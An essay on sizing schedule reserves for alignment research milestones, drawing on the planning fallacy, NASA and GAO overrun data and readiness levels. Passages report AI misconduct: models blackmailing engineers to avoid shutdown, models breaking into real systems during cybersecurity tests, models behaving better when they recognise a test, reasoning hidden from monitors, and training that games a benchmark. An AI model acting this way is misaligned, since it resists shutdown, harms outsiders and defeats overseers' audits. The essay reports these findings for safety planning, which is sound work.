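# Setting contingency reserves for alignment research milestones

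## Milestones, reserves and deadlines

A contingency reserve is time that planners add to an estimate to cover likely delays they can't identify in advance. A builder knows that something will delay a house, but not whether it will be the weather or the window frames, and so promises a date some weeks later than the plan shows. Space and defense agencies do the same with projects that run for years, and auditors track how often the extra time falls short. AI companies have begun to set dates for research meant to make their systems safe, and they too must decide how much time to add.

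Alignment research is the work of getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend, and of finding out whether they do. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, aims for its models to do no harm of their own accord and to follow its constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave. In February 2026 the company set dates for some of its safety work. By October 1, 2026, it planned to have systematic assessments of how its models tend to behave, drawing partly on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. By January 1, 2027, it planned to have an in-house method of finding jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) at least as good as the hundreds of people in its reward program for finding them. The jailbreak goal is safety research with a deadline, though it concerns misuse by people more than the model's own conduct. Its entry in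 Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) includes the warning that "progress may be hard to predict". Anthropic reached the jailbreak goal early and retired the assessment goal.

In a hypothetical case, a team at an AI company wants to develop an audit method, meaning a set of tests and inspections good enough to determine whether the company may release a new model. Managers ask for a single figure, and the team says the work will most likely take 12 months. The company must then turn that estimate into a date other people can rely on.

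### The basic terms

A milestone is a result with a date and a test of whether the team has reached it. In NASA's *PP&C Glossary*, a list of planning terms, a milestone has no duration, and the passage of time alone does not make one. "Twelve months of audit research" is therefore not a milestone.

The baseline is the official date and cost against which an organisation measures later slip. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, holds that managers may change it only through a formal process, and GAO's *Ten Best Practices* lists this as one mark of a reliable schedule. Without such a rule, a project could erase its delays from the record by moving the date. NASA sets the baseline at a review called key decision point C. According to GAO's *NASA* (2026), a yearly assessment of the agency's major projects, a project should have finished developing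 its technology and its preliminary design shortly before that review. The official count therefore excludes any time the project lost while its technology was still immature.

Schedule slip is the final duration minus the planned duration, as a percentage of the planned duration. Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, use this formula to compare NASA programs of different lengths:

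slip = (final duration − planned duration) ÷ planned duration × 100

If the invented audit takes 18 months instead of 12, its slip is 50 percent.

A confidence level is the estimated probability that the work will be finished by a given date. (NASA also uses a joint confidence level, the probability of meeting both the cost and schedule targets.) GAO's *Schedule Assessment Guide* (2015) gives the example of a house whose planned activities add up to a February 10 finish. GAO simulated the job thousands of times, varying the length of each activity within a set range, and the builders finished by February 10 in only about 7 percent of the trials. A contractor who wanted to be 70 percent sure would have to promise March 2. The contingency reserve is the 20 days between the two dates, and it would be larger at a higher confidence level.

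Part of the gap would remain even if teams judged their work well, because work can run late in more ways than it can run early. The spread of possible durations therefore has a long tail on the late side, and the most likely duration is usually shorter than the median. The invented team's estimate of 12 months is a most likely duration, so even if it is unbiased, the team probably has less than an even chance of finishing by then.

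Agencies use different terms for the reserve. GAO calls it "schedule contingency". In its glossary, NASA calls it "margin" and uses "contingency" for weekends and holidays that a late project could work through. Float is the time by which one activity can slip before it delays the whole project. GAO advises against counting float as reserve, because all the activities on a path share it.

Someone also has to control the reserve, and NASA splits that control between the project manager and headquarters. Under a "management agreement", which GAO likens to a contract between the agency and the project manager, the manager controls some spare time and money and can allocate them as problems arise. The "agency baseline commitment", NASA's promise to the White House budget office and Congress, includes a further amount, which headquarters may hold above the project level. A manager who runs out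 has to ask headquarters for more.

This split affects what an overrun figure means. Suppose, with placeholder numbers, that the lead of the invented audit project holds three months of reserve, the company's leadership holds another three, and the company commits itself to month 18. If the method passes its test in month 17, the work has slipped by 42 percent against the team's 12-month estimate but has not slipped against the baseline.

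### The planning fallacy

Skewed durations would call for a reserve even if every forecaster were perfect, and real forecasters also tend to guess low. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky named this tendency the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a technical report for the US Defense Department's research agency. They observed that scientists and writers are "notoriously prone" to underestimate how long a project will take, even after missing their own schedules many times. They attributed some of this to wishful thinking, but people often guess low even when they are penalized for it.

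Kahneman and Tversky base their explanation on two kinds of information. Singular information is about the case at hand, such as the team, the method and the steps. Distributional information is about how similar cases turned out. Planners tend to rely on singular information and neglect distributional information, which Kahneman and Tversky call an internal approach. They imagine the steps and add them up. They leave out each possible mishap because it looks unlikely, although the chance that at least one will happen may be large. For instance, ten independent mishaps with a 5 percent chance each give a 40 percent chance of at least one.

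Kahneman and Tversky argued that adding a "slippage factor" to an estimate to allow for delays is rarely adequate, because the first estimate acts as an anchor and people adjust too little from it. A team that has said "12 months" will find 14 generous. They recommended an external approach, in which the forecaster asks how long such projects usually last instead of trying to foresee the particular ways a plan might fail.

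This advice is hard to apply to alignment research because, as the same report acknowledges, some forecasts have little or no distributional information behind them. One of the report's examples is the date by which someone will find an effective cure for leukemia. Forecasting when an audit method for a new kind of AI system will be ready is more like that than like forecasting when a house will be finished. Kahneman and Tversky suggested a partial solution, which is to ask by what percentage projects exceed their plans. Projects in different technologies may have very different costs and durations but similarly unrealistic plans. This is a reason to record slip as a percentage, though it assumes that optimism works in much the same way across fields. Kahneman and Tversky also said that nobody had yet systematically evaluated their corrective procedures.

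Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, measured the bias. In the first of five studies, they telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were in the last semester of an honours thesis. Each student gave three forecasts of the date they would hand it in: a best guess, a date if everything went as well as possible, and a date if everything went as poorly as possible. The course coordinator recorded the real dates.

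| Forecast | Average forecast (days from the call) | Students who finished in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best guess | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 48.7% |

The theses took 55.5 days on average, 64 percent longer than the best guess. This understates the delay, because the average leaves out four students who had still not finished two semesters later.

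The students' worst-case dates (bottom row) amount to a reserve of about 43 percent on top of their best guesses, yet slightly fewer than half of the students finished by then. Planners commonly ask a team for its worst case and promise that date. On this evidence, the team would miss it about half the time.

The forecasts were still informative. Best guesses and actual durations had a correlation of 0.77, so students who expected to take longer generally did. This suggests keeping a team's estimate and stretching it. In a later study in the same paper, the bias disappeared when the researchers told students to connect their past experience with their forecasts. When other people made the forecasts, they erred in the opposite direction and overestimated how long the students would take. A company that has outsiders make its estimates may therefore end up with too much reserve.

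It is uncertain how far this applies to alignment research. The students were forecasting the last weeks of a familiar kind of task, supported by a course. *Backward planning*, a later paper, lists a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks in which researchers have since found the same bias. A year of research on an open problem is longer and less familiar than most of these tasks, and it would be surprising if people forecast it better.

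### Technology readiness levels

How much a project slips also depends on how mature its technology is at the start, which is usually measured by technology readiness level (TRL). According to the US National Academies, NASA introduced the scale in the 1980s with seven levels, and a 1995 white paper extended it to nine. The definitions below follow the summary by Dubos and colleagues, and the software column condenses NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*.

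| TRL | Definition | What it means for software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed and reported | Research into the underlying properties and mathematics |
| 2 | Concept or application formulated | A practical use in view, still speculative |
| 3 | Proof of concept | Separate components confirm the critical predictions |
| 4 | Components validated in the laboratory | Key components work together |
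| 5 | Components validated in a relevant environment | The whole chain runs in conditions like the intended ones |
| 6 | Prototype demonstrated in a relevant environment | A prototype handles realistic problems at full scale |
| 7 | Prototype demonstrated in the operational environment | A prototype with all key functions works with the real systems |
| 8 | System completed and qualified by test | Debugged, documented and successful in simulated operations |
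| 9 | System proven in operation | Successful use in the real setting |

A "relevant" environment imitates the conditions that matter in the real, "operational" environment. For the invented audit method, the operational environment would be a new model that the company wants to release, with people waiting for the answer. The scale helps guard against mistaking a publication for a tool, because NASA asks for a peer-reviewed paper on the underlying research just to leave level 1, the lowest of nine levels.

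### A deadline that other people move

Most projects have a chosen, written deadline, and people respond to it. In a classroom survey by Buehler and colleagues, students said they had finished about two thirds of their past projects later than they expected, yet they completed nearly three quarters of their projects on the day of the deadline. The fixed date got the work finished even though their forecasts were poor. Anthropic hopes its roadmap will have a similar effect, and describes the published goals as a "forcing function" for coordinating work across departments.

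The deadline that matters for a safety technique is the capability date, the day on which AI systems reach the ability for which the technique must be ready. Nobody knows that date. Anthropic considers it plausible that "as soon as early 2027" its systems could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, weapons development and AI itself, and it expects to have met most of its roadmap goals by then. The roadmap's dates are fixed, but the capabilities they are meant to precede could arrive sooner or later than the company thinks.

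The people who work on safety do not control when the event happens either. Colleagues training the next model, a rival company or a chip supplier can all bring it closer. Anthropic gives a small example in its archive of goals, where it describes applying interpretability techniques to new frontier models as "at risk of taking longer than initial release dates", so even a sound inspection may be finished only after the model is released.

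The contractor in the house example has an uncertain finish date but a fixed deadline, whereas for a safety team both dates are uncertain. An 80 percent chance of finishing by next December is therefore not an 80 percent chance of finishing in time, because the capability might arrive in June.

The contractor creates a reserve by promising a later date, but a team that cannot move its deadline has to find the time elsewhere. Suppose the company in the invented example plans to release its model in month 15, and the team wants six months of reserve on top of its 12-month estimate. The total is 18 months, and putting that in a plan does not delay the release. The team could start three months earlier, accept a lower confidence level, persuade the company to hold the model back, or settle for a weaker audit. If a competitor's progress then brings the release forward to month 11, even the 12-month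 estimate no longer fits. The weaker audit will be the most tempting choice unless someone has written down what "good enough to decide on a release" means.

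## Deciding what counts as ready

A reserve is of little use until everyone agrees on what counts as finished. The audit team may expect a paper in month 12 while its managers expect a release decision, even if both agree on every figure in the plan. Three months of reserve may then be ample for the paper and far too little for the decision.

### Three end points for the same work

A research task can end when the team has done a planned activity, when it has published a result, or when its technique has passed a test on the system it is meant for. The invented audit team could put any of these in its plan, with these invented dates:

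| End point | Planned date | What could make it late |
|---|---|---|
| The team has spent nine months on audit research | Month 9 | Almost nothing |
| The team has published a paper on faults the method found in an older model | Month 10 | Failed experiments, slow writing |
| The method has passed its test on the new model | Month 12 | Failed experiments, a late model, missed faults, rework |

Time spent is not a milestone and needs no reserve. A company that tracked it would record no delays, but still wouldn't know whether it could audit a model.

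A finished paper is a clear milestone, but the team decides what to claim in it. If the method works on only two older models out of five, the team can write about those two and still finish on time, so a few weeks of reserve would probably be enough.

The test on the new model depends on other people. Suppose the training team delivers a near-final version in month 11 and the test takes a month. If the training run finishes six weeks late, so does the audit, however well the research went. If the method misses faults, the team has to repair it and test again. The 12-month estimate refers to this end point, since only a pass on the new model helps the company decide on a release. (Anthropic's jailbreak goal was similar, with the people in its reward program as the standard to match.)

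Someone also has to set the pass mark in advance, in a form that outsiders can check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had extensive non-public data when it reviewed whether Anthropic's models of July 2026 could dangerously speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but could say only that it was "plausible" that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If a milestone depends on a threshold like that, people may still be arguing months after the due date about whether the team met the milestone.

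### Readiness levels for machine learning

NASA's technology readiness levels offer ready-made end points, so a plan could set a milestone such as "level 6 by June". In *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021) adapted the levels to machine learning. They thought NASA's full process was "overkill" for most machine-learning software, but they also thought teams building it usually rush. Their scale starts at 0, and a project must pass a review before leaving each level.

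| Level | Work | What has to be checked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reading, mathematics, a new idea | The head of the lab looks for validity and novelty |
| 1 | Small experiments on sample data | Fellow researchers look for rigor |
| 2 | Trials in simulated settings | Results support the earlier claims and others can reproduce them |
| 3 | Prototype-quality code | Engineers look at software practice |
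| 4 | Proof of concept in a real scenario | The technique is useful on real, representative data |
| 5 | Handover beyond the research team | The team has completed the checks it specified at level 2 |
| 6 | Product-quality code | The software copes when real data differ from development data |

The remaining levels run through deployment. Two of the scale's rules matter for planning an audit. The first is that a system has the level of its least mature part, so polished behavioral tests don't raise the level of an audit that also relies on an experimental interpretability tool. The second is that projects can return to earlier levels. Lavin and colleagues often saw work split at level 2, with some going on to a prototype and some returning to research, and they made this return a normal part of the process. A schedule that allots a fixed number of weeks to each level and assumes steady progress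 doesn't account for these returns.

*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) also adapts the levels to spacecraft that act without direct human control, and its appendix compares separate scales for algorithms, manufacturing, commercialization and human factors. There seems to be no established scale for techniques that make AI systems safe, so a safety team has to borrow one.

The invented audit method is at NASA's level 4, in which key components work together in the laboratory. It has three parts: scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, an interpretability tool for detecting concealed aims, and an automated search of training records. Colleagues trained known faults into the company's previous model, and the three parts together found most of them. Level 5 would require the whole method to run under release-like conditions, with a current model, a two-week limit and no list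 of faults to check the results against.

The method is also at level 4 on the machine-learning scale, but it hasn't passed the review. Planted faults are a form of synthetic data, and Lavin and colleagues hold that synthetic data can't give enough confidence at this stage, even when there are ways to verify that it resembles real data. The team would have to try the method on models with unintended faults. To support a release decision, the method has to reach NASA's level 7, a prototype working in the real setting. That is three levels away, and work that starts from a low level tends to fall further behind schedule.

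### Tests that miss failures

Readiness levels rely on tests to show whether a technology works. When an engine fails on a test stand, the failure is usually visible, and the engine can't detect that it is being tested. A model may be able to, and its failures may be harder to see, so when it passes an audit, either the model is sound or the audit missed a problem.

The risk that a model is faulty despite passing the audit depends on the audit's catch rate. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 1,000 new models have a serious hidden fault and the audit never raises a false alarm. If it catches 80 percent of the faulty models, 920 models pass and 20 of them are faulty, about 2 percent. If it catches only 30 percent, 970 pass and 70 are faulty, about 7 percent. A pass looks the same in both cases, so the team needs separate evidence of the catch rate.

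Reviewers have doubted how reliably real assessments catch problems. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and rested only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Even so, it makes setting a date harder, because if the main reassurance is that models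 can't yet do much harm, that reassurance weakens as models become more capable.

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August, while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, which dated from January. If finding every such incident by July 30 had been a milestone, Anthropic would have marked it as met and learned of the mistake weeks later.

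Models may also behave differently because they recognize a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organizations. Newer Claude models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree over whether improved training or awareness of the test explains the change, according to XenoSpectrum's news report *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If the newer models behaved better because they recognized the test, their better score isn't progress toward a safety milestone.

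Capability tests have a related limit, because they show only the minimum a model can do. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model that exploited 5 percent of a certain class of software flaw in one benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and 100 percent with repeated attempts. Newer tests have the same problem. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release and could not set an upper bound on the model's abilities from the results.

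Samuel Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, thinks researchers are unlikely to reach a thorough understanding of alignment in time, and that "it's even less likely that we'll know we've succeeded". He therefore proposes running many different safety tests, which his essay *Putting up Bumpers* compares to the rails that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. When a test gives a warning, researchers would look for the cause, rewind the training and try again.

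Retrying can make an audit less informative, a problem that hardware teams mostly avoid. An engineer can fix a bracket and put it back on the same vibration table, and the table works as well as before. Each time developers retrain a model until it passes an audit, they favor versions with problems the audit can't catch. Bowman thinks a developer with excellent versions of all the tests he lists could plausibly repeat this loop thousands of times without much harm. With only two or three tests and some bad luck, a handful of rounds could let a dangerous model through. A safety team that uses its reserve for repeated attempts may therefore get less assurance from each one.

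### Readiness that lapses

AI companies replace their models every few months, and an alignment technique that worked on the last model may not work on the next. This differs from a heat shield, which stays ready after passing its tests as long as the spacecraft stays the same.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening at Anthropic. The company had trained its models to behave well almost entirely through ordinary conversations, which was enough while people mostly used the models for chat. By the time of Claude 4, models were also using software tools to carry out tasks. In fictional scenarios involving such tasks, some models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues largely attributed this to gaps in the safety training, which did not cover the new uses.

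A further test measured which repairs carried over to new situations. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of trials that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model always resisted lowered the rate only to 15 percent. Training on examples in which the model also reasoned about its values lowered it to about 3 percent, and using nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1 percent.

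Training on cases like the blackmail test almost solved the problem as measured by that test, but it did not reduce misalignment on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A team whose milestone was "under 2 percent on the blackmail test" could have reached it this way without getting much closer to a safe model.

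Other training carried over much better. Kutasov and colleagues wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Training on these conversations matched the improvement from the test-like scenarios with one twenty-eighth of the data, and it gave a better result on the separate audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of AI systems behaving well cut blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. The gains lasted through later training. However, most of the experiments used small and medium-sized models, and the researchers have no systematic evidence of how well the methods work as models get larger. Anthropic has applied them to every production model since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements.

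A technique's results can also depend on earlier training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about intended behavior, then gave them identical alignment training at the final stage, and the models could end up with different values. A company that changes its early training may therefore have to validate a late-stage technique again.

Seven months after the work by Kutasov and colleagues, their Anthropic colleague Lindsey (2026) gave a less hopeful summary in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible. Some training transfers well, but a team can't assume its own will until it has checked.

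Lindsey also describes how an audit could go out of date. Many audits involve reading the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. An audit that relied on written reasoning could pass its test on one model and miss faults in the next, even though nobody had changed the audit.

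A plan therefore needs time to recheck the technique on each new model. Suppose, for illustration, that the check takes one month and fails one time in three, and that each failure leads to three months of repairs. The work averages two months per model, but any given model takes either one month or four, so a company that allows two months for each will be late a third of the time.

### Dates that partial tests can support

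Dates for safety work can still be useful. A test that misses some failures can support a date if the team knows roughly what it catches and can run it again.

A team can estimate how many faults an audit catches by planting some and counting how many it finds. If the audit finds all 29 of 29 planted faults, the team can be 95 percent confident that it catches at least 90 percent of faults of that kind, because an audit with a lower catch rate would find all 29 less than 5 percent of the time. Smaller samples provide much weaker evidence. After discovering its fourth cybersecurity incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring about coverage, but a scan that caught only 47 percent of such incidents would still find all four about 5 percent of the time.

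Several imperfect tests can also make up for each other's gaps. Six independent tests that each catch half of all faults would together miss fewer than 2 percent. But the tests may not be independent, since a model that can tell when it is being tested might defeat all six. In *Putting up Bumpers*, Bowman proposes that researchers who know every test try to build a misaligned model that passes them all. If they succeed, the tests need work, but if they fail, he counts that only as indirect evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in so many ways.

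Companies already make limited, dated judgments like this. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's deployed models as very low but "not fully negligible" as of summer 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic argued the assessment also applied to future models within a specified scope. A milestone can likewise specify a date, a test and the models for which a pass is valid.

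Research teams can also choose problems that suit such tests. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on problems where it could measure progress by experiment. Lindsey's team made a similar shift, toward work it expects to help immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Completion dates are easier to set for such work, but a company that funded nothing else would neglect deeper questions.

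The reply fails if developers train on the test, as the blackmail results show. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders find it hard to tell whether a company's training has simply taught its models to game alignment benchmarks. A useful milestone therefore requires a test that the people who train the model can't access.

For the invented audit, the milestone could read: "By month 12, the method finds 29 of 29 planted faults in versions of the new model within two weeks. The auditors do not know what the faults are, and nobody has trained the model on the test." This is strict, because even a good method that catches 95 percent of faults would find all 29 only about 23 percent of the time, so it would probably fail at its first attempt. The company could allow one miss, but it would then need 46 planted faults for the same confidence, and the chance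 of passing would rise only to about 32 percent. Preparing the faulty versions also takes time. The team has to settle all of this before it can estimate how long the work will take and how much reserve to add.

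## Overruns in defense and space programs

The hypothetical audit team arrived at 12 months by picturing the work step by step. Kahneman and Tversky would have advised it to ask how far similar projects ran over. Nobody keeps a list of finished alignment audits with their planned and actual dates, so the team has to use records from another field. US weapons and spacecraft programs are a reasonable choice because GAO reviews them every year and many of them depended on technology that did not yet work when managers set the schedule.

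### Weapons programs

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the Defense Department's most expensive programs, with a combined price of more than $2.4 trillion. On average, a major program now takes just over 12 years from its start to deliver its first usable capability. At that point, some military units usually have the system and can operate and maintain it.

The figure of just over 12 years measures total duration rather than overrun, and it is partly a forecast. The 43 major programs that had reached first capability took an average of 132 months, or 11 years. The 17 that had a date but had not yet reached it were expected to take 149 months. The average for all 60 is about 137 months, so the 12-year figure appears to describe the programs still under way. It also omits six programs that do not yet have a new date, mostly because of long delays. GAO expects the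 average to rise.

Some managers keep the final date while the steps before it slip. In this assessment, two programs officially delayed their first capability by more than a year, down from six the year before, but eight others delayed a test, a review or a production decision that has to come first. The Navy's Columbia-class submarine is officially six months late, although the program estimates that the first ship is at least 18 months behind its contracted delivery. The same thing could happen in the invented audit if the faulty test models arrived two months late and the plan still listed month 12 as the final date.

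Immature technology is a major cause of overruns. The Defense Department has a fast track for programs that should produce a working prototype or a fielded system within five years. Of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 began with technologies at readiness level 6 or lower, some at level 3 or 4. GAO generally considers a technology mature at level 7. One program, new engines for the B-52 bomber, now expects its first capability 14 years after it began. The F-15EX, a new version of an old fighter, entered with its critical technologies at level 7 or higher and moved to full-rate production within five years. GAO does not give the average delay at each readiness level, so these two cases illustrate the effect of readiness but don't show how large it is.

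Eleven programs joined the fast track without identifying their critical technologies. The Army took seven years to identify them for the XM30, an infantry vehicle, and then found several of them immature. A team can't rate the maturity of a technology it hasn't listed, so if the audit plan omits the experimental interpretability tool that everything depends on, nobody will ask how mature the tool is.

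Some programs never finish. The Army terminated the M-10 Booker, an armored vehicle, after more than seven years. The Navy cut its Constellation-class frigate program from 20 ships to two after more than five years. The Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling OCX, a ground control system for GPS satellites, after more than 13 years and $7 billion, and a decision was still pending in March 2026. GAO attributes all three outcomes to long delays from development problems that the programs could not overcome, though the Army wrote in its own memorandum of ending obsolete and ineffective programs. Schedule slip cannot be calculated for a project that never finishes, and no contingency reserve is large enough to cover such a project.

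### A few projects carry most of the delay

NASA's record is easier to use because each project has an original date to compare with the outcome. In its July 2026 review, GAO counted 18 major NASA projects in development, with 14 years of cumulative delay among them. Four projects account for 13.7 of those years:

- a set of solar electric thrusters (4.1 years)
- a quiet supersonic aircraft (3.8 years)
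- the Orion crew capsule (3.0 years)
- NISAR, a radar satellite built with India (2.8 years)

The average delay is about nine months, but only one project came close to that, at about seven months behind. Twelve had no recorded delay, one launched early, and the other four each ran at least 33 months late. A nine-month reserve would have been enough for the first 14, most of which didn't need it, and far too short for the other four. An agency with many projects can still plan around the average because the punctual ones offset the late ones, but a company with a single audit can't.

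Cost overruns are also concentrated in a few projects. GAO's 2025 review covered 53 NASA projects that had finished development since 2009 or were in the last phase of it. Three of them, all tied to the Artemis Moon program, accounted for almost half of the total overrun, while 30 stayed within 15 percent of their original development budgets. Cost overruns and schedule delays usually occur together.

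The most useful figures for setting a reserve come from Prince (2019), in *The Efficacy of NASA's JCL Policy*, who measured slip as a percentage. Prince, who managed an engineering cost office at NASA, compared the schedule each mission had at its preliminary design review with the date it launched. The 38 missions with complete data slipped by between zero and 116.1 percent. The mean was 28.2 percent and the median 20.9 percent, and the gap between those two reflects the long tail of late missions. (Missions with a joint confidence level slipped about as much as those without one.)

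In the same data, missions with longer plans did not slip by a larger percentage (the correlation between planned length and slip was about −0.2), which gives some support for setting reserves as a percentage. But the average slip was unstable over time. Prince grouped the missions into three-year periods between 2001 and 2015, and the average slips were 18, 37, 18, 35 and 14 percent. Each is roughly double or half the one before, so a planner who relied on the latest few missions could easily have set a reserve twice or half as large as the next few needed.

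Prince also found a correlation of 0.69 between cost growth and schedule growth in development. This supports using GAO's cost figures as a rough guide to delay.

### What the delay figures leave out

NASA sets a project's baseline only after technology development, so 17 of its 36 major projects have none yet and cannot be counted as behind schedule. Mars Sample Return, a plan to bring Martian rock to Earth, was one of several projects on which NASA stopped work or announced a pause, and it contributed nothing to the total delay. Prince's figures have the same limit because they also begin at the preliminary design review, by which point GAO advises projects to bring their technologies to technology readiness level 6. The 20.9 percent median therefore covers only the period after most of the research is over.

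A new baseline can hide earlier delays. NASA may set one when a project's costs grow too much, and all four late projects have received one. The table uses the dates GAO reports.

| Project | Original date | Latest approved date | Actual or expected date | Delay from original | Delay from latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar electric thrusters | Dec 2024 | Oct 2028 | Jan 2029 | 49 months | 3 months |
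| Supersonic aircraft | Jan 2022 | Oct 2024 | Oct 2025 | 45 months | 12 months |
| Orion | Apr 2023 | May 2024 | Apr 2026 | 36 months | 23 months |
| NISAR | Sep 2022 | Oct 2024 | Jul 2025 | 34 months | 9 months |

The four projects are almost 14 years late in total when measured from their original baselines, but less than four years late when measured from their latest ones. GAO's total uses the original dates, but an agency or company that reported only against its current plan could truthfully give the smaller figure. The thruster project is the most extreme case. A new baseline in March 2022 removed nearly four years of delay from the count, and the project team already expects to miss even the January 2029 date.

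Cancelled and halted projects also make the record look better than it would otherwise. The table of delays shows zero for a cancelled NASA project to fly aircraft with electrified engines, and for three Moon projects that NASA stopped or paused in early 2026: a launch tower, a larger version of its Moon rocket, and a small space station. The tower's contractor was behind schedule, and the station had a corrosion problem that threatened its launch date. If NASA had let them continue, they would probably have added to the total delay. GAO also left two cancelled weapons programs out of its individual assessments. One of them, a Navy hypersonic missile, had finished its fast-track effort earlier than planned, "though without delivering capabilities".

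GAO lists 52 NASA projects that ended development between 2007 and 2026. Three were canceled, and two satellites launched but never reached orbit. Both satellites still count as having completed development.

The total also changes when projects enter or leave the list. Between the 2025 and 2026 reviews it rose from 13.1 to 14 years, even though the projects in development recovered a net month over the year. It rose because two projects that were a combined 12 months ahead of schedule left the list. Next year Orion, the aircraft and NISAR will leave, which will cut the total by about nine and a half years, but this improvement won't reflect faster work.

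A few of the distortions make schedule performance look worse than it was. The Roman space telescope counts as about seven months late because NASA's committed date is May 2027, yet the project was aiming for August 2026, two months ahead of its original baseline. NASA added a docking system to Orion after setting its first baseline, so some of Orion's delay came from extra work. NISAR's last delay, of three months, followed the failure of another Indian launch. More careful scheduling of NISAR itself would not have prevented that delay, but a reserve has to cover such events too.

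The published figures probably understate how far an estimate without reserves, such as the hypothetical team's 12 months, will slip. NASA's plans already include reserves, so the recorded slip is only the delay that remained after managers had used them. For example, managers of the larger Moon rocket covered a one-month delay with reserve, and the project still counted as on time, with one month of reserve left.

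### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting turns a record like this into a reserve. Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management* builds the method on Kahneman and Tversky's work and applies it to large construction projects. Flyvbjerg attributes overruns to both optimism and "strategic misrepresentation", in which sponsors deliberately keep estimates low to win approval. A correction based on past outcomes covers both because it doesn't depend on why the estimate was wrong.

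*Reference Class Forecast* (2020), a presentation by Oxford Global Projects, a consultancy that sells such forecasts, describes the procedure. The planner finds a group of similar finished projects (the reference class), works out how their overruns were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution according to the acceptable risk of an overrun.

Suppose the audit team takes Prince's 38 missions as its class. They resemble the audit in being one-off technical projects that end in an event that can go wrong. They differ in length, since the shortest plan in the data was 27 months for this phase, more than twice the audit's. The distribution runs from zero to 116.1 percent, with its midpoint at 20.9. The last step is to choose a point in it:

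- At the median slip, 12 months becomes 12 × 1.209 = 14.5 months. Half of the missions did better than this and half did worse.
- At the mean slip, it becomes 12 × 1.282 = 15.4 months.
- At the largest slip, it becomes 12 × 2.161 = 25.9 months.

Using the median gives a reserve of two and a half months, which would just fit before the invented company's planned release in month 15 but would leave the team with only an even chance of being ready. For better odds, the team needs a higher point in the distribution, and Prince gives none between the mean and the maximum.

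In 2004 the UK Department for Transport published such figures in a table of "uplifts", the percentages that planners add to a cost estimate to reach a stated chance of staying within budget. A rail planner who wanted an 80 percent chance had to add 57 percent. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), which Oxford Global Projects prepared for the UK government, used much more data and also covered schedules. Each cell in the table below gives the median, then the 80th percentile.

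| Project type | Cost uplift, 2004 | Cost overrun, 2020 | Schedule overrun, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15%, 32% | 16%, 47% | 11%, 57% |
| Rail | 40%, 57% | 19%, 60% | 20%, 61% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23%, 55% | 20%, 62% | 4%, 40% |
| IT systems | not in this table | 0%, 50% | 0%, 58% |

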